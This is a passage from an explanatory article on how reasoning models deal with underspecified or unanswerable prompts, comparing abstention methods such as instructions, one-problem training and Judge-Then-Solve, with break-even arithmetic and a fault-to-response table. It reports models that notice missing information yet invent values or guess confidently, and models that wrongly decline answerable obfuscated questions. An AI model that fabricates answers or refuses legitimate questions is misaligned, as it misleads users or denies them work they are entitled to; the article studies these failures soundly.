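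The cause is often that the model notices a problem but doesn't act on it. *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking* (2025) reports that reasoning models wrote two to four times as much when a problem lacked necessary information. They often spotted the gap early but kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured noticing the gap and declining to answer separately. Qwen3-30B mentioned the missing information in its reasoning on 52.9% of such questions but declined to answer only 21.1%.

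People handle unanswerable questions more efficiently than reasoning models do. Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) tested 83 people in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. The participants took about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, and they recognised the unanswerable ones more reliably than any of the reasoning models did. Their task was somewhat easier, because they only had to choose between "answerable" and "not definitively answerable" before explaining their choice. The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing, so the rest was probably wasted. When Tsvilodub and colleagues rewarded models for stopping at that point, the models declined more reliably and their reasoning became 44% shorter on average.

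### What it costs to decline more often

A short instruction can greatly increase how often a model declines to answer. Li and Gu told Qwen3 models to answer if the information was sufficient and to abstain otherwise. They then trained each model to behave the same way without the instruction, using only the payphone problem and ten training steps. The model with the instruction served as the teacher, so the training needed no correct answers or labels.

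For Qwen3-8B, this worked better than the instruction, including on questions about history and graduate-level science. The missing information was essential, because the improvement disappeared when Li and Gu restored the missing rate and repeated the training on Qwen3-4B. But the payphone problem gave the best result of the seven incomplete maths problems they tried on that model, and two of the others hardly helped, so anyone copying the method will probably need to try several.

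Gu and colleagues trained models to write down whether a question is answerable before solving it, and to stop immediately if it isn't, a method they call Judge-Then-Solve. The table compares these methods, with figures in per cent. The two studies used different questions, so figures can be compared only within each study.

| Study and model | Method | Unanswerable questions declined | Accuracy on answerable questions | Break-even share |
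|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Gu, Qwen3-8B | None | 47.8 | 92.1 | – |
| | Instruction | 78.7 | 90.0 | 6.4 |
| | Training on one problem | 85.9 | 89.1 | 7.3 |
| Gu and colleagues, Qwen3-30B | None | 21.1 | 97.5 | – |
| | Instruction | 65.8 | 94.0 | 7.3 |
| | Judge-Then-Solve | 72.4 | 93.4 | 7.4 |

The last column gives the break-even share of unanswerable prompts, above which a method prevents more invented answers than it loses correct ones. If the method increases the share of unanswerable questions that the model declines by g points and lowers accuracy on answerable ones by d points, the break-even share is d / (g + d). For the instruction to Qwen3-30B, this is 3.5 / (44.7 + 3.5) ≈ 7.3%.

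If 2% of a service's prompts are unanswerable, that instruction would prevent about 89 invented answers in every 10,000 prompts but lose about 343 correct ones. The instruction could still be worthwhile in medicine, where an invented answer can do serious harm. If an invented answer is ten times as bad as a lost correct one, the share of unanswerable prompts at which the instruction breaks even falls to about 0.8%.

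The wording of the instruction may also matter. With Gu and colleagues' instruction, Qwen3-30B failed to answer only 1.2% of the answerable questions, so unnecessary refusals explain only part of the 3.5-point loss. The instruction also required the model to use as few tokens as possible, which may have caused more mistakes. Li and Gu's instruction had no such requirement, and Qwen3-4B lost only 0.3 points with it.

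These drawbacks could be greater for obfuscated prompts. Both studies took their answerable questions from ordinary benchmarks. A model that has learned to look for missing information might decline the problem about Yara's brownies because "the first person mentioned" has no name, even though the answer is 40. Before a service encourages its model to decline, a tester should give it obfuscated questions with known answers and count how many it refuses.

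### Questions the model doesn't know the answer to

A clear, answerable question can still be beyond a particular model. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) distinguishes such questions from ones that are unanswerable in themselves. A search may supply the missing fact. If not, the model should say that it doesn't know.

How many wrong answers a model gives depends on how much it knows as well as how often it guesses when it doesn't know. A model that answers 80% of questions correctly and guesses on half of the rest gives wrong answers to 10% of all questions. So does one that answers 50% correctly and guesses on a fifth of the rest. A designer should compare the share of all questions that each model gets wrong, as well as the share it declines.

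### Choosing a response

A running system usually can't tell in advance which fault a prompt has, so it is reasonable for the model to check first whether the prompt has exactly one answer, as in Judge-Then-Solve, and then reason at low effort if it does. If it doesn't, the model can name the missing detail or the competing readings, which also shows the user what to clarify. The table matches each fault to a response, but it draws on separate experiments, so designers should test these choices on their own service's prompts.

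| Fault | Response | Main cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangled wording or irrelevant text, but one answer | Reason at low or medium effort | About 130 to 300 extra tokens per question on MMLU-Pro | The model solves the wrong problem or applies the wrong rule |
| Wording that still causes errors after reasoning | Rewrite the prompt, then answer | An extra model call | The rewrite drops a detail or changes the question |
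| Misleading additions that recur across many prompts | Train the model on evolving distractions | A training run and access to the model's weights | The model doesn't resist other kinds of distractor |
| Two likely readings | Answer both | A slightly longer response | The model overlooks one of the readings |
| Many readings, or a costly mistake | Ask the user | A delay and an interruption | The model doesn't ask, or asks something irrelevant |
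| A missing detail that the user may know | Ask for it, or give a formula | Another message, or a less definite answer | The model notices the gap but invents a value |
| A false premise or no known answer | Decline and explain why | Some correct answers lost on other questions | The model declines an obfuscated question that has an answer |
| A clear question that the model can't answer | Look it up, or say that it doesn't know | A search, or no answer | The model guesses confidently |
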